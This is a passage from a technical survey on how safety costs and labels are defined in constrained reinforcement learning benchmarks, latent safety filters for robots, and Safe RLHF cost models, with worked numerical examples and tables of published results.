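In Safety Gym's Goal task, a robot drives to a series of targets during an episode of 1,000 steps. The hazards are circles on the floor that the robot can drive through. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues assigned a cost of 1 to each step in which the robot did anything unsafe, even if it did several unsafe things at once. They left the limit on total cost to the system's designer but used 25 per episode themselves, which allows violations in 2.5% of steps.

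In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) extended the suite and kept the limit of 25 for every constrained algorithm they tested. Their version also includes tasks in which a walking or swimming robot earns more reward by moving faster but has to obey a speed limit.

| Task | When a step has a cost | Limit per episode | What the rule leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, level 1 | The robot is inside one of eight hazards | 25 | A vase that the robot can hit for free |
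| Goal, level 2 | The robot is inside one of ten hazards, touches one of ten vases or sets one moving | 25 | Vases that the robot leaves out of place |
| Velocity | The robot's speed is above a threshold | 25 | Everything except speed, including how the robot moves |

In level 1 of Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* task, the robot can sense the vase. The task's page lists 48 distance readings for the robot, 16 of them for vases. Hitting the vase adds no safety cost, so a policy that hit it in every episode could still have a cost of zero. This is a design choice, since the designers say so openly and assign a cost to hitting vases at level 2.

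Level 2 covers only part of the harm to vases. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *free geom* page, the default cost applies when the robot touches a vase or makes it move. The code can also add a cost for a vase that is no longer in its original place, but users have to switch this on. If the robot knocks a vase across the floor, the default cost stops once the vase comes to rest, even if it is far from where it started.

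A cost of 0 or 1 also doesn't measure severity. Hitting a moving obstacle at full speed for one step adds 1 to the total cost, while resting gently against a vase for 25 steps adds 25, which is the entire limit.

### What a limit of 25 means

Low and colleagues and *CRAX* also use a limit of 25, but how strict that limit is depends on the task. Ji and colleagues trained a simulated car on level 1 of Goal without a constraint, and its average cost was about 59, so it would have to reduce its cost by a little more than half to meet the limit. The unconstrained HalfCheetah, the running robot from earlier experiments, had a cost of 933 and would need a 97% reduction.

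The formula for the cost matters too. In *CRAX*, the cost of a hazard region grows as the robot goes deeper into it. The documentation for Safety-Gymnasium gives a formula of this type:

cost = weight × (radius − distance from the centre)

With a weight of 1 and a radius of 0.3, each step at the centre has a cost of 0.3, so a robot could stay there for 83 steps before its total cost passed 25. With a 0/1 cost, it would reach 25 after 25 steps. The graded cost is close to zero near the edge, so an agent can cross the edges of many hazards while adding very little to its total.

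Some researchers set a separate limit for each task. *Safe CoR* (2024) uses 0.025 for a Goal task and 0.02 for a Button task, where the robot also has to avoid four moving obstacles. A simulator can't show which of these limits is right, because no violation injures anyone.

Some rules do not describe a danger. In *CRAX*'s Spider Lift task, a robot must keep certain legs off the ground, and each higher level adds another leg to the rule. This makes the task harder, which is useful for comparing algorithms, but success at the task is weak evidence that an algorithm would keep people safe.

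### Speed limits taken from an algorithm

The speed limits in Safety-Gymnasium have a similar problem. According to its *Safe Velocity* page, the designers trained each robot for one million steps with PPO, a common algorithm that ignores costs, and set its limit at half the top speed it reached. A better algorithm or longer training could have produced a higher limit. The limit is unrelated to the speed at which the robot would fall over or hurt someone.

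The designers later changed the limits, in some cases by a lot.

| Robot | First version | Second version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2.5745 | 2.6222 | +2% |
| HalfCheetah | 2.8795 | 3.2096 | +11% |
| Walker2d | 1.7075 | 2.3415 | +37% |
| Hopper | 0.37315 | 0.7402 | +98% |
| Swimmer | 0.04845 | 0.2282 | +371% |
| Humanoid | 2.3475 | 1.4149 | −40% |

A humanoid running at a steady speed of 2 never breaks the first limit but breaks the second at every step, so its cost over 1,000 steps rises from 0 to 1,000 with no change in behaviour. For a Hopper moving at 0.5, the cost falls from 1,000 to 0. Both versions label every step correctly by their own rules, so checking the labels would find no errors.

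Agents give up a lot of reward to stay within these limits. When Ji and colleagues trained HalfCheetah with a Lagrange multiplier, its cost fell from 933 to 0 and its reward fell from 7,014 to 3,025. This trade-off is intended in a benchmark, but a real robot with a badly chosen limit would lose 57% of its performance without becoming any safer.

### Costs that ignore context

A wrong threshold is fairly easy to correct once someone notices it, but no threshold can fix the fault in Low and colleagues' lane rule, which penalizes time spent outside the lane.

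Suppose one car slows down and spends three seconds outside its lane to pass a fallen tree. Another drifts out of its lane for one second at high speed on a clear road. If each tenth of a second outside the lane adds 1 to the safety cost, the careful car has a cost of 30 and the careless one 10. A limit of 25 rejects the careful car and accepts the careless one. No limit accepts only the careful car, because any limit high enough to accept a cost of 30 also accepts a cost of 10.

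Training on this cost could also make the detour more dangerous. If the careful car passed the tree at twice the speed, it would spend only 1.5 seconds outside the lane, and its cost would drop to 15. An agent trained with a limit of 25 would therefore have a reason to speed up when it should slow down.

An engineer could multiply the cost by the car's speed and set it to zero when something blocks the lane. Low and colleagues point out that the weather also matters, and someone has to think of every condition in advance. The car must also measure each condition. A simulator stores the tree's position, but a real car needs a perception system to detect it. If that system misses the tree, the improved rule penalises the detour again. TraCeS avoids this by leaving the judgement about context to whoever labels the episodes.

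### Harm that nobody listed

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, study harms missing from the specification. They define a negative side effect as an undesired effect of the agent's actions that its model does not include. In their example, a robot has to push a box across a room as quickly as possible. Its model covers everything relevant to that task but not the effect of pushing a box over a rug, so the robot takes the fastest route and dirties the rug.

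*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) argues that hand-made specifications are usually incomplete and that more capable systems will be better at exploiting the gaps. It proposes rewarding the agent for keeping other tasks possible, so that nobody has to list every harm. Such methods also require design choices. Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that a related approach, which penalises any departure from a baseline state, may also penalise changes that people would welcome.

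Their own approach learns the missing penalty after the robot is in use. The robot collects feedback on its actions, trains a model to predict the penalty in other states, and plans again. The new plan can fall short of the best possible task performance by at most a set amount, called the slack. If the direct route across the rug takes 20 steps and the route around it takes 26, the robot can go around only if the slack is at least 6.

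This reverses the priorities of a CMDP, because the designer limits the loss of reward and the robot minimises harm within that limit. That may be reasonable when the harm is a dirty rug but not when it is an injury, and Saisubramanian and colleagues restrict the method to side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic.

The robot's state description must also contain enough information to predict the harm. If it records only positions, the robot can learn to avoid one rug but will not recognise another elsewhere. If the robot cannot learn the penalty or has no way around the rug, a person can change the room instead, for example by rolling up the rug.

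### What feedback repaired

*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) measured how well feedback can fill such gaps. The agent starts by assuming that none of its actions has side effects. It then asks about selected states, and a classifier extends the answers to similar ones. The agent adds a penalty of 5 for a mild side effect, such as breaking a vase on a carpet, and 10 for a severe one, such as breaking a vase on a hard floor. It then plans a new route.

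The table shows the average cost of completing the task, excluding penalties for side effects. An ordinary move costs 1.

| Task | Harm missing from the specification | No feedback | After feedback | True penalties known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City navigation | Damaging grass, especially where there are puddles | 36.1 | 49.2 | 51.4 |
| Vases | Breaking vases on the way to the goal | 36.0 | 63.0 | 54.5 |
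| Box pushing | Pushing an unwrapped box through a hazard zone | 39.8 | 46.2 | 44.6 |

The agents without feedback had the lowest task cost but did the most unlisted harm. A designer who looked only at the specified task would have preferred them. After feedback, the agents took longer routes or wrapped the box first, and they did no more harm than agents that chose their questions in other ways.

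In the vase task, the agent with feedback reached its goal less efficiently than the agent that knew the true penalties. It may have learned to treat some safe states as unsafe and made unnecessary detours around them, but the gap of 8.5 is only slightly larger than the second agent's standard error of 6.7.

The agent's interpretation of an answer can create errors even when the person makes none. If a person corrects an action, the agent treats every other action in that state as unacceptable, including harmless ones. If the agent asks which of two actions is safer and both are harmless, the answer is random and the agent marks the other action as unacceptable, which is a false alarm. If both are harmful, the agent marks one as acceptable, which is a miss. When an answer gives no severity, the agent uses the highest severity. Among feedback types used alone, corrections still reduced side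 effects with the fewest answers, though they require a person to watch the robot continuously.

People still write the penalties by hand. If the penalty is 10 for breaking a vase and 1 for each move, even an agent that knows everything about vases will break one on a hard floor when avoiding it takes more than ten extra moves.

The three tasks were also easy to repair. Programs simulated the feedback, and the method assumes that every answer is immediate and accurate. In the vase task, the classifier had to distinguish only three situations: no vase, a vase on a carpet and a vase on a hard floor. A real home contains many more kinds of objects, and its owner can give feedback only about damage they notice.

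### From the simulator to a physical robot

An agent that obeys even a well-written rule in simulation may break it on a physical robot. Constrained agents are prone to this because they often earn the most reward just inside the limit. Suppose, for illustration, that a simulated Hopper runs at a steady 0.72, below its limit of 0.7402, with a cost of zero. If the physical robot's motors make it 5% faster, it runs at 0.756 and breaks the limit at every step, for a cost of 1,000 over 1,000 steps.

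The physical robot also needs a sensor to measure its speed. If that sensor reads 5% too low, it reports about 0.718 and the recorded cost stays at zero. Engineers who compared the recorded costs would conclude that the policy had transferred safely.

The agent's observations can be as unrealistic as its motors. Safety-Gymnasium's *Objects* page describes a "pseudo-lidar" that checks all objects of one kind and writes the distances of those in range into the agent's observation. Each kind of object has its own set of readings, which ignore every other kind. The agent can therefore sense a vase behind a pillar, or a hazard that is only a circle on the floor. A real lidar would miss both because it measures the distance to the nearest surface. The suite includes a more realistic version, but according to the page, it makes the tasks significantly harder.

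Ray and colleagues describe their environments as inspired by practical safety problems in robotics, not as exact simulations of them. They rearrange the objects every episode so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route. The rearranging prepares the agent for new layouts, but not for a slippery floor or a weak motor.

Robust constrained reinforcement learning aims to cover such differences. It requires the cost limit to hold in every environment within a chosen set 𝒫:

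max over P in 𝒫: E_P[Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

If the set includes motors that make the Hopper up to 10% faster, the robot has to stay below about 0.67 in the original simulation, giving up some speed for a safety margin. The guarantee covers only the environments in the set. The cost c stays the same, so a robust policy for level 1 of Goal may avoid the hazards on a slippery floor and still hit the vase.

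A safety rule can also go out of date when the robot or its surroundings change. In *Reinforcement Learning With Imperfect Safety Constraints*, Ro, Lüttgen and Wolter (2022) considered a safety monitor that calls some unsafe states safe, for example because the system has been damaged. They trained a second component on the monitor's output to recognise these hidden unsafe states and block the actions that lead to them. On a simulated inverted pendulum, this reduced violations by 37%. Because the component learns from the monitor, it is unlikely to recognise a kind of harm that never leads to a warning. Ro and colleagues were still working on ensuring that it covers every unsafe state.

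The pendulum result comes from simulation, as do the benchmark scores from Ray and colleagues, Ji and colleagues and *CRAX*. A cost below 25 in their tables is therefore weak evidence of how often a physical robot would break the same rule. To find out, researchers would have to run the same policy in simulation and on a physical robot, and count the robot's violations with an independent instrument, because errors in the robot's own sensors may also distort the count.

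### Scoring agents with the cost they trained on

Most studies of wrong labels in control tasks hide or corrupt a simulator's cost, train an agent on the result, and then score the agent with the original cost. Low and colleagues did this in their experiment with flipped labels. Such experiments measure how well a method works with damaged labels, but they cannot reveal a fault in the simulator's rule because they use that rule as the truth.

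On level 1 of Goal, for example, a method that recovered the rule perfectly would get a perfect score while letting the robot hit the vase. A method that also learned to avoid the vase would rank lower because its detours would reduce its reward.

Ordinary benchmarks have the same weakness. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many of them compare algorithms by the reward and cost of the final policy. It also describes a measure based on the average cost over all of training, which counts the accidents along the way but relies on the same cost. *SB-TRPO* (2025), a method for hard constraints, also uses the costs that come with Safety-Gymnasium.

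Tests of safety filters can be circular too. Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained camera-based filters in four simulated environments for *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*. The simulators supplied the failure labels for training and also defined the violations in the final test. In one task, a humanoid robot had to put an apple in a bowl, and the only failure was its hand touching the bowl, so throwing the apple would not have counted as a violation.

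To detect a faulty rule, researchers need a second measure that the agent does not train on. Ray and colleagues mention an older suite, AI Safety Gridworlds, which gives the agent a visible reward and scores its safety with a hidden function. In Anand and Saisubramanian's comparison, the agent without feedback likewise trained only on its task, and the researchers also scored it on side effects. Low and colleagues' small study with a human annotator also used an outside judge, but only to decide whether a robot had fallen.

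Level 1 of the Goal task could be used, with little extra work, to test for harm that the safety cost leaves out. Researchers would train agents on the hazard cost as usual and also count how often the agents hit the vase, which that cost doesn't cover. Someone still has to write this second measure, which is hidden from the agents, so such a test can find only the omissions that its designer has thought of.

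## Failure classifiers in learned world models

Some failures, such as sweets spilling out of a soft bag, are easy to recognise in a photograph but, unlike a collision with a vase, hard to simulate or define with a formula. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) therefore built a safety filter from recorded robot data and labelled images. They called it a latent safety filter, after the latent state, a list of numbers in which a neural network summarises the robot's camera images.

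### From labelled images to a fallback action

In their main experiment, a robot arm had to handle an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The researchers recorded 1,300 runs. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of them, picked up the bag safely in 150, and spilled sweets on the table in the other 150. The researchers then hand-labelled the images that showed a spill.

Next, they trained a world model on the recordings. Its encoder turns camera images into a latent state z, and its transition model predicts the next latent state z′ for any action. They also trained a failure classifier ℓ(z), which should score safe states positive and spills negative.

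The classifier recognises only spills that have already happened. To find doomed states, a learning algorithm starts from recorded situations and tries out actions inside the world model, so the robot doesn't have to spill any more sweets. From these imagined rollouts it learns a safety value V:

V(z) = min( ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) )

The maximum selects the best available action, and the minimum keeps the lowest score along the way. V(z) is therefore the lowest score the robot will reach from z if it acts as safely as it can, and a negative value means that it cannot avoid failure. In practice, training uses a slightly discounted version of this equation, which has a unique solution.

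The critic from Srinivasan and colleagues estimated the risk under one policy, whereas V is calculated assuming the safest possible action at every step, so the same filter can guard any controller, including a person with a joystick. Fifteen times a second, the filter predicts the latent state that the proposed action would lead to. If the value of that state is above a threshold (0.3 in this experiment), the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, a fallback policy learned along with V takes over and picks the action with the highest value.

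In a simulated test, a robot had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In one failed run, the classifier flagged only step 28, after the blocks had fallen. The safety value was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip.

### How one classifier error spreads

As with the safety critic, an error in one state also affects earlier states. Suppose a robot holds a bag by the wrong end. At step 1 it can still put the bag down, which has a value of 0.8, but from step 2 on it can no longer prevent a spill. The scores below are invented.

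| Step | Correct score | Value | Score with a miss | Value with the miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Holds the bag level | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2. Bag swings open end down | 0.7 | −1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 3. Sweets slide towards the opening | 0.6 | −1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 4. Sweets lie on the table | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The classifier is wrong only about the sweets on the table, but steps 2 and 3 now look safe as well. With a threshold of 0.3, the filter lets the robot swing the bag.

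This example assumes that the classifier also misses the spill in later images. If it missed the spill in one image but recognised it in the next, the minimum would bring the value at step 4 back to −1. The classifier therefore has several chances to detect a lasting failure, but it may have only one chance to detect a brief failure, such as bumping into someone and pulling back.

A false alarm spreads to earlier states less easily than a missed failure does. An earlier state gets a negative value only if every action leads to a state with a negative value, so the robot can still take a route around the false alarm if there is one. But a single missed failure within reach can make a state look recoverable when failure is unavoidable. The fallback policy chooses actions that lead to high values, so it may even steer the robot towards the missed failure.

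Gaps in the world model have similar effects. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a filter on data from a simulated car that never turned right, the filter treated states as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a collision.

A classifier's accuracy alone is also a poor guide to how well the filter works. In the task with the apple and the bowl, Tabbara and colleagues compared several vision networks without further training. The network whose classifier best matched the true labels, with a correlation of 0.77, produced a filter with 3.5 violations per episode, while a network with a correlation of 0.45 produced a filter with 1.3. The order reversed when the filters used the world model to look one step ahead instead of judging the proposed action directly, so the result depended on more than the labels.

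### Results with familiar and unfamiliar bags

To test the Skittles filter, Nakamura and colleagues trained a bad controller that lifted the bag by its closed end. The filter cut the share of runs with a spill from 73.4% to 26.4%, and three of the four remaining spills involved a single sweet. A good controller lost one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, which suggests that the filter rarely interfered with it. Each condition had only 15 runs, so these rates are rough.

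The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M bag, which are stiffer. The researchers suspect that the vision network recognised the new bags as similar, but the transition model, trained on one kind of bag, mispredicted how they would move. Better labels for the Skittles images would not correct the transition model's predictions.

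The labels also determine in advance what counts as a failure. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose later by showing the filter an image of the situation to avoid, such as clutter in one part of a table. The filter treats a latent state as a failure if it is similar enough to that image. Similarity in the original latent space did not always match what people meant, so *AnySafe* trains an extra network to measure it and sets the threshold using pairs of images labelled as similar. Lowering the similarity threshold makes the robot keep further away from the situation in the image.

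### Labels from a sensor the robot no longer has

In the Skittles experiment, a person could check every label from the same images the filter used. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies labels that depend on something an ordinary camera can't show.

In one experiment, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax got hotter than 72°C. The labels came from an infrared camera on the arm's wrist. A program marked a state unsafe whenever the average brightness of the wax in the infrared image exceeded 0.75, which corresponds to 72°C. The researchers recorded 180 runs and trained one safety filter on ordinary and infrared images and another on ordinary images alone. Both filters learned from the infrared labels.

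Each filter was tested in 20 trials. The one with infrared images always lifted the pan in time, while the one with ordinary images failed to prevent overheating in 85% of trials. An ordinary image doesn't reliably show the wax's temperature, although wax often melts visibly when it overheats. Matthew Kim and colleagues call this an estimation gap, meaning that the observations don't contain enough information to tell whether the current state is safe.

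The image-only filter usually intervened early enough, at an average brightness of 0.59, well below the limit, but its fallback policy then left the pan on the hotplate. False predictions of overheating by the world model may explain why. When given recorded actions and run 16 steps ahead, the model wrongly predicted overheating in 14.9% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the model with infrared. In one example, it predicted overheating even though the robot was lifting the pan. If the model predicts that lifting the pan is as dangerous as leaving it, the maximum in the value equation gives the fallback policy no reason to lift it.

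In a simulated version, such a filter learned to keep a failure from appearing in the camera images. A vehicle starts in a hot zone and becomes unsafe if it gets too hot, but the ordinary camera shows burn marks only after the vehicle leaves the zone. The filter trained on ordinary images learned to stop inside the zone, where the vehicle overheated without any burn marks appearing in the images. With infrared images, the filter learned to accelerate out of the zone. The hidden contacts below the robot arm's workbench would create the same incentive to keep failures out of the images.

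### Why 87% accuracy hid the problem

To measure how much the images reveal, Kim and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the encoder's output. With ordinary images of the wax, it labelled 87% of held-out cases correctly, but its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on safe and unsafe states) was only 63%.

Accuracy and balanced accuracy can differ widely when unsafe states are rare. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 images show overheated wax. A classifier that correctly labels 42 of those and 828 of the 850 safe images has an accuracy of 87%, but it detects only 28% of the unsafe states, and its balanced accuracy is 63%. A classifier that labelled every image safe would have an accuracy of 85% and a balanced accuracy of 50%.

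The researchers also estimated the share of the uncertainty about the label that an image removes:

share removed = (H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the safety label before the image X is observed, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Ordinary images removed about 22% of the uncertainty, and infrared images removed 80%. This difference is much clearer than the difference in accuracy, 87% versus 97%.

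### Failures that images reveal too late

In a second task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The researchers counted spilling as a failure and labelled a state unsafe once more than five grains were visible outside the bottle. They collected 650 runs, half of them with an empty bottle. One world model received only camera images, while the other also received readings from a touch sensor on the robot's finger.

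On this task, the simple classifier recognised spills with a balanced accuracy of 99% from ordinary camera images alone. But the images don't show whether the bottle contains any rice until the first grains fall. Kim and colleagues call this a prediction gap, because the robot can identify the failure when it happens but can't reliably predict it.

A controller that plans its movements in short sequences, called action chunks, poured from a full bottle 50 times without intervention. The image-only model had predicted a failure probability below 0.2 for more than half of the chunks that then caused a spill. The model with the touch sensor made this mistake for only one chunk.

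F1, a common measure of classification quality, again barely reflected the difference between the two models. Their 16-step predictions scored 0.988 and 0.991 over all the recorded test cases, but when the two disagreed, the model with the touch sensor was right about 75% of the time.

### Two remedies and their cost in caution

For the wax, the researchers trained a third world model that took only ordinary images as input but learned to reconstruct the infrared images too, so the robot needed no infrared camera after training. With this filter, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

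The training improved the predictions of how actions affect safety, so the fallback policy learned to lift the pan. It did not add any information about temperature to the ordinary images, and the encoder's output still removed only about 15% of the uncertainty about the label. The filter still timed its interventions poorly. It intervened at an average brightness of 0.52, compared with 0.70 for the filter with an infrared camera. If brightness rises evenly with temperature, these correspond to roughly 67°C and 71°C. The timing also varied about three times as much, so a cook using this filter would often lose heating time unnecessarily.

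The rice experiment left the world model unchanged and adjusted the threshold for blocking an action. Conformal prediction set the threshold, as in the shields for the taxiing aircraft, using the 50 recorded spills as calibration data and a target of missing about 12% of spills. To meet that target, the image-only filter had to block any chunk with a predicted failure probability of 0.02 or more, while the filter with the touch sensor could use a threshold of 0.24.

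With a full bottle, both filters let the robot spill in 14% of 50 trials, close to the target. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the image-only filter stopped the robot in 82% of trials and the filter with a touch sensor stopped it in 40%. Calibration therefore reduced missed spills but increased needless stops.

### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

Both tasks used situations similar to the training data. Outside those data, a world model may predict a safe outcome for a dangerous action because the data don't include the real outcome. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car driving into a forbidden area that the training data never covered. In the model's prediction, the car jumps to a safe position. A filter trained on such predictions learns to classify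 driving into the area as safe.

Their method, UNISafe, trains several extra networks to predict the next latent state. The networks tend to agree on familiar actions and disagree on unfamiliar ones. If u measures their disagreement and ε is a threshold, the filter replaces the classifier score with

min( ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) )

where κ is a positive constant. The score becomes negative if the classifier detects a failure or if disagreement exceeds the threshold. It then enters the same value equation, so the filter also avoids states that inevitably lead to unfamiliar ones.

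Seo and colleagues set the disagreement threshold ε with conformal prediction on familiar runs. This limits how often the filter mistakes a familiar action for an unfamiliar one, but it doesn't guarantee that a new danger will cause enough disagreement to exceed ε.

The method was tested on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Each filter ran from 1,000 starting positions.

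| Filter | Failed | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |
| UNISafe with a cruder measure of uncertainty | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |

UNISafe prevented a third of the failures that remained with the ordinary latent filter, but it took control about five times as often. The researchers did not count how many of these interventions were unnecessary, though the extra unfinished runs suggest some were. The cruder measure also reacts to randomness that more data would not remove. It prevented slightly more failures than UNISafe but left more than a quarter of runs unfinished.

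A test on a physical robot replayed 50 recorded attempts at Jenga in which the tower had collapsed. The tower still fell in 82% of replays with the ordinary latent filter and in 8% with UNISafe. Because every original attempt ended in a collapse, the test measures how often a filter misses a failure but reveals little about how often it intervenes needlessly.

More varied training data can make the extra networks unnecessary. When trained on 1,000 cautious runs and 50 random ones from a simulated car, the ordinary filter classed 30% of unsafe states as safe, and UNISafe classed 5% as safe. With 500 random runs, both filters had a balanced accuracy of 97%. But those random runs included collisions, which may be unacceptable with a real car.

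### Adjusting to observed prediction errors

Networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) demonstrated this in a simulation where a slippery patch, absent from the training data, made a car 1.5 times as fast. The disagreement among UNISafe's networks stayed below the threshold until the car crashed.

Their filter, published in September 2026, checks the world model against what happens. At each step it measures the distance between the latent state that the model predicted and the one that the encoder infers from the new image. Recent errors determine a radius r, and the filter then uses the lowest safety value within that distance of the next predicted state ẑ:

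adjusted V(ẑ) = min of V(z) over all z within distance r of ẑ

If the predictions have been accurate, the radius r is small and the filter behaves much like an ordinary one. On the slippery patch, the prediction errors rose sharply, which lowered the adjusted value, and the fallback policy steered the car away in time. At the start of a run, when there are few errors to learn from, the filter uses the largest radius allowed.

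Cao and Bansal then tested a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under normal conditions, their filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the others. When they changed the timing of the model's predictions or delayed its images, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often classed the situation as unfamiliar and took over repeatedly until the robot stalled. Their filter finished the task most often, but it left more runs unfinished than under normal conditions, partly because the controller had never learned to continue after an intervention.

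Researchers compared filters in 480 runs on a physical robot arm, which had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed both failed and successful throws to count how many failures each filter prevented and how many successes it spoiled. When the images arrived ten frames (about two thirds of a second) late, the researchers' own filter prevented twice as many failures as the next best one.

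The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. It bounds how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, not how often the robot fails. For a 200-step run with the simulated arm's settings, the error exceeds the radius on at most 38.5% of steps, with a probability of at least 95%. The guarantee also assumes that the run resembles the calibration runs, which may not be true once the filter intervenes.

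The method can respond to an error only after the error appears in the images. For the overheating wax, the predicted and inferred latent states might agree perfectly because neither contains the temperature. The filter also relies on the original safety value, so if the classifier scored a whole region of failures as safe, searching nearby states may not reveal the danger.

### Where the labels enter training

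A filter can reduce failures simply by stopping the robot more often. Tabbara and colleagues found this in a navigation task where they adjusted the vision network while training the filter. For one network, the adjustment cut violations from 73.4 to 48.5 per episode but also lowered the success rate from 86% to 32%. With no filter, the agent had 61.1 violations per episode and always reached its goal, so the filter trained without this adjustment made the agent less safe than having no filter.

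*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, November 2026) traced some of this caution to the latent state. A world model learns to predict future latent states, and it can do this well even if its encoder discards details that matter for safety. If the encoder then gives a safe situation and a dangerous one the same latent state, the filter has to allow both or refuse both.

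To measure the problem, the researchers grouped similar latent states and actions into cells. Suppose one cell contains 50 safe actions, a second contains 30 safe and 2 unsafe ones, and a third contains 20 safe and 8 unsafe ones. A filter that makes one decision per cell must block the second and third cells to stop every unsafe action, which also blocks 50 of the 100 safe actions. The researchers call this share of safe actions the overlap, and they proved that no such filter can block a smaller share without allowing an unsafe action in the data. A trained classifier can treat actions in the same cell differently, so the overlap is not a strict limit for real filters.

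One experiment compared three ways of using the labels in a simulated maze, where a planner steered a ball past walls and a block. The input included the ball's position and speed, but only the camera images showed the block. Each filter was calibrated to accept about 2% of unsafe actions.

| What the labels train | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions near the block accepted | Goals reached |
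|---|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier on a finished world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| The world model itself, along with its usual task | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| A separate encoder for safety | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The first filter met its overall target of 2% but accepted 15% of the actions that the block made unsafe. Calibration controls the total number of misses but not how they are distributed across different dangers. An engineer who checked only the total would not notice that the filter ignored the block.

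A further test used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so the same action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The first filter refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs, intervening needlessly in the safe scene, and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116, missing the danger in the unsafe scene. The filter with the separate encoder made the right decision in both scenes for 86% of pairs.

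Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of its goals, but the ball hit a wall in 37% of episodes and the block in 11%. The filter with the separate encoder kept the success rate at 72% and reduced wall collisions to 6% and block collisions to 1%. The other two filters cut wall collisions to 1% or less, but they stopped the ball from making progress in more than 60% of episodes.

The separate encoder helped more when the filter had to be stricter. When Mootz and colleagues let only 0.2% of unsafe actions through, the first filter blocked 67% of safe actions, while the filter with the separate encoder blocked 28%. When they let 20% of unsafe actions through, all three filters blocked about 4% of safe actions.

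A separate encoder can recover details the world model discarded, but it can't recover anything the camera never recorded, such as the temperature of the wax. The study covers only one maze and one world model, and the researchers trained each of the first two designs only once. They calibrated the filters on random actions, so the 2% target may not hold for the actions a planner chooses.

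## Safety labels in language model training

No program can check with certainty whether a piece of advice is harmful, the way a simulator can check whether a ball has touched a block, so developers of language models rely on people or other models to judge the text. The language model is the agent, its state is the conversation so far, and its action is what it writes next. The label usually covers a complete answer, so it is more like a label for a whole episode than a label for each step.

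### A cost model for text

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought safe reinforcement learning into reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. In ordinary RLHF, people pick the better of two answers, so they have to weigh helpfulness against harm in a single choice. Dai and colleagues had annotators judge the two separately. Annotators marked each answer as safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and as unsafe otherwise. They then ranked pairs of answers to the same question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a complete and well-organised reply ranks higher for helpfulness, while a refusal ranks as less harmful.

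Two networks learn from these judgements. A reward model learns the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model C learns from both the harm rankings and the safety labels. For a pair in which annotators ranked answer w as more harmful than answer l, training reduces

loss = −log σ(C(w) − C(l)) − log σ(s_w · C(w)) − log σ(s_l · C(l))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and s is +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term shrinks as the cost of the more harmful answer rises above that of the other. The last two shrink as unsafe answers move above zero and safe ones move below it.

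Suppose w is unsafe and has a cost of 2, while l is safe and has a cost of −1. The loss is about 0.49. If an annotator had marked w safe by mistake, the loss would be about 2.49, and training would lower the cost of w. The ranking limits the damage because it still pushes the cost of w above the cost of l. But the ranking term depends only on the difference between the two costs, so lowering every cost by 3 wouldn't change it. Only the safety labels determine where zero lies, so if annotators are consistently too lenient, zero ends up in the wrong place and the rankings can't correct it.

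The language model then trains for the highest average reward while a Lagrange multiplier keeps the average cost under a limit, as in a CMDP. Since C is a score that can be negative, very safe answers can offset a harmful one. Three refusals with a cost of −2 each and one harmful answer with a cost of 5 average −0.25, which satisfies a limit of zero.

After three rounds of labelling and training, crowdworkers judged 2.45% of answers to the evaluation questions harmful, compared with 53.08% for the original model, Alpaca-7B. They also found the new answers more helpful. Dai and colleagues compared the method with fixed penalties at seven weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 5 or more sacrificed helpfulness, weights of 0.5 or less reduced harm too little, and even the weights in between did worse than the method's moving multiplier. Using a plain safety classifier's output as the cost also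 reduced harm much less, which suggests that the rankings contain information that the yes-or-no labels lack.

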